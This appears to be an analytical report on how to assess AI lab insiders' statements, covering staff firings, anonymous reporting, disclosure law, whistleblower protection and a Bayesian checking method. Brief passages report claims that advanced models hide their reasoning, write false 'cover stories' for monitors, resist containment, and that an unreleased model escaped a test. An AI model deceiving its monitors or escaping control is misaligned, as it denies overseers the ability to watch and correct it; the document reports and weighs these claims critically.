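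OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. As with Ghori, the order of events is clear, but not whether her objection led to the firing. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation itself sends a message to everyone who still works there.

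On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, allegedly for sharing confidential information with a third-party safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

The three dispute the accusation, writing that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Their side appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers,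 who sympathise with them. OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing further evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

Korbak's case is the most awkward for OpenAI because he had been its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so talking to safety organisations was part of his job. If he misjudged what he could tell them, an engineer without that role could easily misjudge what to tell a podcast host. That engineer may also have little legal protection. A policy expert whom Nolan quotes says California protects reports to the government or within the company, but not to the press.

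OpenAI's researchers had been criticising company strategy in public for months before the firings, so the firings don't prove that OpenAI punishes criticism. Curi describes them as a limit on an unusually tolerant culture. An employee could reasonably conclude that it is safe to call the company reckless but dangerous to explain how its systems work, which is what safety researchers mostly need to know.

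### Anonymity as a way round the restraints

AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously took concerns about AI to journalists. Six cases involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. In one case, from April 2025, sources said OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions of the models than the ones it released.

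AIWI compares these sixteen with six named whistleblowers, whose cases unfolded over several years, and concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. Anonymous reporting may well be more frequent, but these numbers don't measure that, because AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, and most of the named ones concern companies such as Facebook and Tesla rather than AI labs. AIWI also did not ask the companies to confirm what the sources had said.

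Anonymity does not always protect sources, as one of the sixteen cases shows. In February 2026, sources revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the information. If only five people know a test score, publishing it exposes all five to suspicion. Careful sources and reporters therefore leave out numbers, dates and model names, which readers would need to check the story.

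### What more than two dozen sources told Axios

The Axios story of 24 November 2026 has this weakness. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI about their most powerful unreleased models.

| What the sources said | How Mills identifies them | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely | More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates | How many work at either company, and how many employees "many" is |
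| The models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests | "The sources" | Which models and tests, and how often control failed |
| The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for monitors | Sources reporting what researchers say | How often this happens, and how anyone established it |
| Executives may choose profits over safety | Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean | Which decisions they have in mind |
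| Executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are | Multiple employees of leading AI companies | Which companies and executives |

The article draws on more than two dozen people, a large number for such a story, so it is very unlikely that one disgruntled employee made it up. But a particular claim, such as the one about cover stories, might rest on two or three people who attended the same meeting. Some sources also worked outside the labs and may have been repeating what friends inside had told them.

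Some sources believed researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. The headline, which called the models "too powerful to ever release", reflects only the gloomier view.

Public evidence supports parts of the account. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so at least one internal model was extremely capable. The Hugging Face attack had shown that an unreleased model could escape a test. Koch notes that OpenAI's paper on GPT-6 Astra described the model as harder to monitor, which makes the claim about hidden reasoning more plausible. The story's most alarming claim is that the newest models are impossible to contain. This evidence does not establish that, and supporting it would require test records.

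Neither company disputed the sources' description of the models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost, and added that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Reporters who bring anonymous claims to a company can thus get a new fact on the record, and the training delay is easier to rely on than the claims that led the company to disclose it.

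### Critics who gave their names

Two months earlier, several Anthropic researchers had openly made similar criticisms. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned in a series of posts on X, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC13 Houston. Neither company immediately responded to the agency.

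Resignations like this are fairly common at AI labs, but it was more unusual for senior colleagues who were staying to agree with him by name. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and said he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

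Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is the most credible part. A lab might benefit from claims that its technology is dangerously powerful, but it is unlikely to benefit when its own alignment lead says, weeks before a planned share sale, that the lab doesn't know how to make that technology safe. His 10% estimate is harder to use because it is personal, and agreement between colleagues who read the same research adds little to it. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic than the comparison suggests, because it covers only the next ten years.

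An anonymous staff survey could test Marks's remark about seniority, and would also show whether he was generalising from the people he knows.

The named critics revealed almost nothing confidential. Coxon described attitudes, Hubinger gave his own estimate, and the hacks that Marks cited were already public. The anonymous sources went further in November, with claims about how unreleased models behaved in tests and about a debate over whether to train new ones at all. But Hubinger had already expressed their central worry under his own name in September, when he wrote that the speed of development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

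## What legal duties apply to what is said in an interview?

A false statement about safety can break the law on a podcast as well as in a report, but regulators and investors have an easier case when it is in a report. California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any form, but it excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, and no court appears to have applied the ban to an interview. Consumer protection law covers more subjects, and securities law gives investors further remedies once a company sells them shares. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic did so on 19 November. US law gives very little protection to employees who tell a podcast host the truth.

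### Does California's ban cover a podcast?

California's *SB 53* (2025) bars AI developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

The act does not define "statement", but a spoken remark probably counts as one. The penalty clause lists statements separately from the documents that labs have to publish, which suggests that the legislature meant to cover more than documents.

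The ban applies to the developer, so California can't use it to fine an engineer for a podcast remark. To fine the company, the state would have to show that the employee was speaking for it. That would be easy with a chief executive or an official spokesperson, but hard with someone like Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who said he was writing in a personal capacity. Saachi Jain's interview about GPT-6.1 Astra would probably count as OpenAI's statement, because she was explaining a company decision.

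Some of the claims that outsiders most want to check fall outside the ban because of their subject. Dario Amodei's remark that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code was not about catastrophic risk. His claim about DeepSeek's bioweapons safeguards was closer to that subject, but the ban covers only what a developer says about its own models. Greg Brockman's description of OpenAI's secure sandbox is a borderline case because a model's escape counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could hurt many people or do enormous damage. OpenAI could argue that Brockman was talking about ordinary security.

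The act also excuses a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If a lab's spokesman today denied a test that had taken place, as Microsoft's Frank Shaw did over GPT-4 in India, but colleagues had misinformed him, he would have acted in good faith. The case would then depend on whether he should have checked further. A court may well expect less checking before a live answer than before a system card that many people reviewed, so the same false statement could be lawful on a podcast but unlawful in a system card.

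The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late changes to the bill that cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban applies to all frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The version that the governor first signed, in December 2025, banned false statements only "in documents produced under the Act", according to the National Law Review, so it would not have covered interviews. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties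 to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The ban is untested because the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

### Consumer protection law reaches further

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices on any subject. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, and the claim does not have to appear in an advertisement. But a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, and fines follow only if the company breaks the order.

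On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the labs told customers with what they knew. The agency has not announced a finding that either company deceived anyone.

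The inquiry could make executives say less in interviews, whatever its outcome. An executive who expects to answer questions under oath has good reason not to discuss the same events on a podcast first, since a small inconsistency between the two accounts could be used as evidence.

States have similar powers. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and, unusually, Sam Altman personally. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on users more than catastrophic risk, but it shows how a lawyer can use a spoken remark. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", taken from an NBC News report, as an example of marketing that made ChatGPT seem more reliable than it was. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*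 (2026). Altman's lawyers could reply that nobody would take such a slogan literally, a defence courts often accept for vague praise.

California's own suit is closer to AI safety. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure sandboxes. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified.

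The Unfair Competition Law has none of SB 53's limits on subject matter, and it may also cover remarks made in a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a campaigner sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court allowed the suit because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. By that reasoning, the law could cover a lab executive who tells an interviewer that the company watches all its agents, if the remark is partly meant to win customers. A sincere opinion about how dangerous AI will become would be much harder to challenge.

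### When a true warning becomes evidence

Leaders can also create legal trouble for their companies by telling the truth. In November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, drew up a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes years of spoken and written warnings by the companies' leaders, such as Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs write that the companies "are not wrong", and use the warnings to argue that the companies know they can't control what they are building.

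California uses warnings in a similar way. Its complaint cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade, and quotes current and former employees on the risk of losing control "in the very near term". Neither suit has reached a judgment, but a company lawyer reading them would notice that false reassurance in an interview is a legal risk, and that even a true warning can be one.

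### Publicity before a listing

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Its main part, the prospectus, describes the business and its risks. The Securities Act of 1933 limits other publicity so that investors rely on the prospectus.

| Period | What the rules allow | What an interview can cause |
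|---|---|---|
| Before filing | No offer of shares to the general public, and publicity that stirs up interest in the shares can count as an offer | The SEC may delay the listing |
| After filing, before SEC approval | Spoken offers, and written offers through the prospectus; a recorded interview counts as written | The company may have to file the interview with the SEC |
| The first 25 days of trading | Normal business publicity, but dealers must still make the prospectus available to buyers | Contradictions with the prospectus may invite lawsuits, so lawyers usually advise restraint |

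Interviews have caused problems in both earlier periods. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing, and Google added the text to its registration statement. The same year, Salesforce postponed its listing after *The New York Times* ran a profile of its chief executive, Marc Benioff.

Before a company files, it may keep releasing the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers, so a lab can still publish a system card. But for a company that is not yet listed, this exception does not cover forecasts. Just before a listing, a chief executive who predicts on a podcast that AI will soon transform the economy therefore takes a greater legal risk than an engineer who explains a published test.

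### Misleading investors

Securities law is stricter about a company's registration statement than about an interview. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act without proving intent to deceive. For a false remark in an interview, investors usually have to rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers statements in any form. They must then show that the speaker knew the remark was false or was reckless about its truth, and that it caused their losses.

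Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies too, including OpenAI. In 2018 the SEC used it against Elon Musk over a tweet that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, so even an informal remark can be expensive. However, a jury later cleared Musk in a suit by investors over the same tweet.

Once a company is listed, its forecasts receive some legal protection. If a speaker says that a remark is a forecast and refers listeners to a document listing what could go wrong, investors will find it hard to sue over a failed forecast. This is why listed companies' executives often begin public talks with such a disclaimer. The protection does not cover forecasts made in connection with a company's first sale of shares to the public.

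Another rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), bars a listed company from giving important facts to selected investors first. If an executive tells a fund manager something that could move the share price, the company must make it public at the same time. If the executive disclosed it by accident, the company must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours.

Regulation FD does not generally cover what executives tell reporters, but podcasts can be a problem because investment firms run some of them. A host who manages money and records an interview on Monday for release on Friday would know any important fact in it four days before other investors. The company could ask the host to keep the conversation confidential until Friday, but its lawyers would probably prefer to announce the fact before the recording. Interviews are therefore less likely to be where a listed lab first discloses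 anything that would move its share price.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its leaders' warnings

In September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". Anthropic amended its registration statement on 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned in the new version that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

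The prospectus passage describes how large a disaster could be, and Amodei's figure estimates how likely a bad outcome is. The two are consistent, but an investor or a regulator would want to know both. If the prospectus had included a probability, investors would have asked how Anthropic calculated it, and Amodei's figure was a personal judgement that no calculation could support very well.

The prospectus warning is also weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Disclosing a risk protects the company, because investors can't easily complain about a danger they were told about, so lawyers have a reason to include every serious risk they can think of. No rule required Amodei to give a figure, so his 25% is better evidence of his own view, although "really, really badly" could cover many outcomes short of human extinction.

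Formal filings are a better source than interviews on subjects a podcast host might not think to raise. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, as Curi reports, and that the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The second warning also matters to safety researchers, because a regulator could influence the models' safeguards.

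Spoken remarks can still help investors check a prospectus. If the prospectus had described Anthropic's work on aligning superintelligence as nearly complete, investors could have cited Evan Hubinger's post saying that the company did not yet have a plan for it.

### Did staff say less around the listings?

No one appears to have compared the number of interviews, or of facts in them, before and after the two listings. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports that critics expect being a public company to test Anthropic's commitment to safety, but that is a prediction about the company's conduct.

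In the available examples, some people at the labs still spoke publicly. Hubinger and Marks criticised the pace of AI development under their own names weeks before the planned share sale. Anthropic's spokesperson disclosed the delay in training a recent model five days after trading began. Altman gave long interviews in October and December while OpenAI was preparing its own listing. But these cases became known because someone spoke, and an engineer who declined an invitation on a lawyer's advice would leave no similar trace.

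Google DeepMind offers a longer record because its parent company has been listed since 2004. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis still gave dated forecasts of AGI in interviews, so listing evidently doesn't stop senior staff from making them. It may do more to discourage staff from disclosing new facts about products and incidents, which are more likely to affect the share price.

A researcher could test this by counting checkable claims per hour in long interviews with Anthropic's staff in the first halves of 2026 and 2027. Comparing these with Google DeepMind's interviews from the same months would help separate the effect of the listing from changes across the industry.

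### Whom can an employee safely tell?

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The developer must not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

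The act helps an employee who reports only to those on this list. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This partly answers the complaint that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove. But the list does not include reporters, podcast hosts or outside safety organisations, so the act would be little help to the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October for allegedly sharing confidential information with such an organisation. The late changes to the bill also removed protection for contractors. An older California law covers employees in other jobs who report violations to the government or within the company.

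The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic misled investors about a model's safety, an employee could report it to the SEC. However, in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court whose territory includes California held that the Act does not protect leaks to the press. The court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a newspaper.

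European Union law offers broader protection. Its whistleblower directive covers people who go public after the authorities have failed to act on a report, or who have reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger.

| Who hears it | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A government authority | Protected, if it is the Attorney General or federal | Protected, if it is federal | Protected |
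| A reporter or podcast host | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in limited cases |

The European conditions resemble those the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to accept. They help staff in Paris or Dublin much more than they help the larger number in San Francisco. Even in Europe, an employee who mentions a worrying test result on a podcast would probably not be protected unless she had reported it first or faced an emergency.

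### More careful claims, or fewer of them?

These laws should make false claims less common, but they discourage specific claims more than vague ones. Company records could contradict Brockman's figure for the engineers moved to security, but nobody could disprove Jain's "extremely high bar". A cautious lawyer would remove the figure and leave Jain's phrase, although the figure is far more useful to a researcher.

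People disagreed about this effect soon after California passed its law, including in the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that labs already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another replied that a company can always have more. The good-faith exception and the small penalty make SB 53 alone unlikely to silence anyone. Lawsuits by investors and states are a greater threat, because damages can far exceed $1 million and lawyers can search years of recordings for a damaging sentence.

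For most staff, the threat of dismissal probably matters more than any of these penalties, which fall mainly on companies and their leaders. Companies can respond by requiring approval for interviews or having a communications officer sit in. The statements staff still made would be more accurate on average, but they would contain fewer of the awkward details that made Sulaiman Ghori's podcast about xAI informative.

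A stock market listing may make up for some of this loss by requiring companies to disclose facts in formal filings. Under a 2023 SEC rule, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is important to investors. Anthropic or SpaceX would therefore probably have to tell its shareholders about a theft of model weights, even where California's law requires no report.

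## How should a researcher use an interview statement?

Researchers can use an interview statement as evidence if they record the speaker's exact words, the date and the question, and then look for support from a source independent of the speaker. Even careful organisations sometimes skip these steps. DeepSeek's founder described a gap in efficiency in 2024, but in September 2025 Anthropic told Congress that he had admitted "earlier this year" to a fourfold computing disadvantage.

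A researcher should give more weight to a statement that the speaker would have been unlikely to make if it were false. Admissions that hurt the speaker are therefore stronger evidence than boasts, though a warning about dangerous AI can also be a boast. Independent assessors working inside a lab could check many staff claims against the lab's records, but their first two assignments were short and narrow.

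### How researchers handle such statements now

The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of AI companies' revenue, funding, staff and computing costs, taken mainly from company disclosures, executives' statements and media reports. Each figure has a confidence label, based on how credible the source is and how specific the report is, and usually a note with the supporting evidence.

Sometimes a spoken remark corrects a written one. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. That December, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told an investor conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." Epoch AI quotes her remark and lists the deal as still under discussion. Anyone relying only on the announcement would have overestimated OpenAI's funding.

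Epoch AI's *Estimation* defines confidence labels for technical figures, such as the computing power used to train a model. Each label means a 90% chance that the true value is within a certain factor of the estimate, which is 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". If a speculative estimate were 100, the true value could easily be 5 or 2,000. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-4 speculative because it depends on secondhand reporting about training time and hardware.

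These labels work for quantities but are less useful for a claim such as "our newest model hides its reasoning", where the main doubt is whether the claim is true.

Two well-known indexes rely mostly on what companies publish or submit. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. Its researchers searched for public information for the first edition, but *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked developers to report on each item. Under that method, an employee's podcast remark would presumably count only if the company repeated it in its report.

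The other is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the experts rely mainly on what companies disclose, their public policies, research and "reporting", and also use answers to a survey. "Reporting" could include press interviews, but the list has no separate category for podcasts.

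### A procedure for checking one statement

1. Find the recording. Published transcripts contain mistakes and edits. In the transcript of a 2024 podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, the California bill SB 1047 appears as "SP 10 47". Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* carries a notice that it is "lightly edited for clarity". If there is no good recording, note that too. A reporter for Platformer relied on handwritten notes for some of Altman's remarks at a dinner because the restaurant was too loud for a phone to pick them up.

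2. Copy the exact words, with the question and the date of the conversation. The publication date can mislead, as it did when *Fortune* republished Altman's 2030 forecast nine months later. The question can change what an answer covers, as with Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of the code, which came in an answer about jobs.

3. Note the speaker's role and what the speaker could have seen. Sulaiman Ghori worked with xAI's AI agents, but he may only have heard about the leases for its data centres.

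4. Separate observations from opinions and forecasts. Kokotajlo offered all three in the 2024 podcast. He described conversations he had had with colleagues at OpenAI, judged that AI companies would take on far too much risk, and guessed that AGI would arrive around 2027. Other people who were present could confirm the first. The second is a judgement that listeners can only weigh against other judgements, and events will settle the third.

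5. Look for corroboration, and trace each supporting source back to its origin. Five articles that quote the same interview are one source.

6. Record later corrections without deleting the original. When the *Financial Times* published a new figure for OpenAI's revenue in 2026, Epoch AI kept a note of the earlier reports of about $70 billion a year. It also explained the difference: the higher figure came from investors who had tried to include revenue that OpenAI's cloud partners did not share with it.

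### How much should a statement change a researcher's mind?

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% probability corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the chance that the speaker would make it if it were false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

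Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab monitors all its internal AI agents. An executive then says on a podcast that it does. Executives would say this 90% of the time if it were true, but also 60% of the time if it were false, because the claim makes the company look good. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.64, and the probability from 30% to only 39%.

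Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab's monitoring failed last month, and an executive then admits that it did. Suppose also that executives would admit a real failure only 20% of the time, but would invent one just 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds of a failure rise from 0.43 to 8.6, which is a probability of about 90%.

All the numbers in these examples and in the table are invented.

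| What the speaker says | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We monitor all our agents" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 30% | 39% |
| "Our monitoring failed last month" | 20% | 1% | 20 | 30% | 90% |
| The same admission, from someone who may have misunderstood a colleague | 20% | 5% | 4 | 30% | 63% |
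| "Our next model may be too powerful to control" | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 30% | 35% |

The admission is much stronger evidence than the boast, even though most executives would keep quiet about a real failure. Silence is therefore only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If the executive does not mention a monitoring failure in an interview, the probability that there was one falls only from 30% to 26%.

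As the third row shows, raising the chance of a false admission from 1% to 5% lowers the final probability from 90% to 63%. Nobody can measure how likely a false admission is, so researchers should try several values and see whether their conclusion holds. The calculation won't give a precise answer, but it makes them consider how often people would say the same thing if it were false.

Likelihood ratios from several speakers can be multiplied only if the speakers learned the fact independently. Statements from two executives who had separately checked the monitoring would raise the probability from 30% to 49%. If the second executive only repeated what the first had said, the probability would stay at the 39% reached after the first statement.

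### When an admission costs the speaker little

Warnings about danger are the main exception to the rule that damaging statements deserve trust. An executive who says that the next model may be too powerful to control is also advertising its capability to investors and customers. The executive might give the same warning about a fairly ordinary model, which is why the likelihood ratio in the last row of the table is so low.

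It helps to separate what a warning implies about the model's power and about the lab's own work. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence than any remark about how powerful AI will become, because it was about the lab's own work.

A researcher should also consider whom the speaker was addressing. In July 2026 someone leaked the minutes of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less than its larger Chinese competitors did, because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips". American officials enforcing export controls would read this as a damaging admission, but Liang was talking to investors, and any who worried about DeepSeek's supply of chips would have found it reassuring. He had a reason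 to exaggerate, so a researcher should not give the statement the weight of a public confession.

Using leaks can also make people less open in the future. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round and delayed plans to list the company. He will probably say less the next time he meets investors.

A statement can also hurt the speaker's former employer without hurting the speaker. Kokotajlo's criticism of OpenAI is stronger than most because he stood to lose money if it damaged the company. By the time he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI had restored the shares he had been prepared to give up. But he was also well known as a critic by then, and changing his mind would have been awkward.

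Finally, people can be honest and wrong. Kokotajlo argued on the podcast that commercial pressure leads people at AI companies to talk themselves into convenient conclusions and sincerely underestimate the risks. His fellow guest, the think-tank scholar Dean Ball, thought better of the labs and called them "pretty responsible actors", but he accepted that his hunch should not decide policy. If Kokotajlo is right, an insider's reassurance is weaker evidence than it sounds, even if it is sincere.

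### Notes from a meeting that nobody recorded

In 2021 Sam Altman answered questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI risk. One participant posted a summary on the forum. The Decoder's *OpenAI* explains that it was later removed at Altman's request because he preferred a more off-the-record exchange. No recording exists. The Decoder still based an article on the summary, but warned readers not to treat the remarks as an official announcement.

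Altman's remarks had changed before they reached The Decoder. Some of his answers had lasted several minutes, and the notes reduced each to a sentence or two and left out the question. One attendee complained that this removed Altman's hesitations. For example, according to the notes, he said that GPT-5 might pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human, but that this probably wasn't worth the effort. The attendee remembered him mainly explaining why OpenAI was unlikely to try. The note-taker, who had warned readers that the notes were not verbatim, saw no real difference between the two versions.

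Such differences matter when a researcher scores a speaker's record. The Decoder wrote that Altman had confirmed GPT-4 would work only with text. The GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 could also interpret images. OpenAI may have changed its plans, Altman may have been talking about an early version, or the note-taker may have misheard him. Nobody can tell without a recording, so counting this as a failed forecast would be unfair.

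The Decoder's article also covers an earlier rumour about GPT-4's size. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, had told *Wired* that the model would have 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He said he had heard this from OpenAI. According to the meetup notes, Altman said OpenAI was not aiming for that size. Both reports are secondhand and they conflict, though the notes were at least written by someone who had heard Altman speak.

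The people at the meetup also disagreed about whether a ban on recording ruled out publishing notes. A researcher who finds notes like these should ask the speaker's permission before publishing them. If the speaker refuses, the researcher may still be able to use the notes to choose questions for the next recorded interview.

### How a remark about efficiency reached Congress

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates an interview that Liang gave to the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024. Liang said that the design of Meta's Llama models, which many Chinese companies copied, was about two generations behind the best. The interviewer then asked where this gap came from.

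Liang estimated that China's best models might need twice as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result, because of how they were built and trained. They might need double that, or four times as much in total, because they also learned less from their data. Liang said DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps. Later in the interview, when asked about fundraising, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

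Liang made two separate points, that Chinese labs got less out of each chip and that DeepSeek could not buy the chips it wanted. ChinaTalk translates his figure as four times the computing power, and MR Online translates it as "four times the resources." In both versions he is comparing China's best models with the world's best, not DeepSeek's stock of chips with anyone else's.

| Date | Source | The fourfold figure | The chip restrictions |
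|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Liang, in ChinaTalk's translation | China's best work may need four times the computing power for the same result | The company's problem, in a separate answer about fundraising |
| January 2025 | Heim and Huang | DeepSeek's leaders "openly acknowledged a 4x compute disadvantage" | Widen the gap in computing power, DeepSeek's "primary constraint" |
| September 2025 | Clark, answering Representative Seth Moulton | Chinese labs need "up to four times more computing power" for equal abilities | Offered as an example of how chip limits hold China back |
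| September 2025 | Clark, answering Representative Haley Stevens | Liang "admitted" that DeepSeek has a "4x compute disadvantage" | The company's "primary constraint" |

The change began with a guest post by Heim and Huang for ChinaTalk about what coverage of DeepSeek had missed. "Compute disadvantage" sounds like a shortage of chips, but Liang had been describing inefficient use of them. The post quoted both of his answers, so a careful reader could notice the difference, but it joined them with "He added", as if the second had followed directly from the first.

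Jack Clark's written answers for Anthropic dropped the quotations. Clark told Moulton something close to the original, though he presented it as a result of limited access to chips. In his answer to Stevens, he used almost the same phrases as Heim and Huang. His link to the 2024 interview contains a tag showing that the link came from Heim's blog, so whoever drafted the answer probably found the remark there.

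Clark also told Stevens that Liang had made the admission "earlier this year", meaning 2025. The interview Clark linked to was fourteen months old. According to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a news story from January 2025, Liang had given only two media interviews by then, one in 2023 and one in 2024.

The wrong date is the more serious error, because Liang spoke before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, the models that became famous for performing well with little computing power. His estimate of an efficiency gap may have been badly out of date by the time Congress read it.

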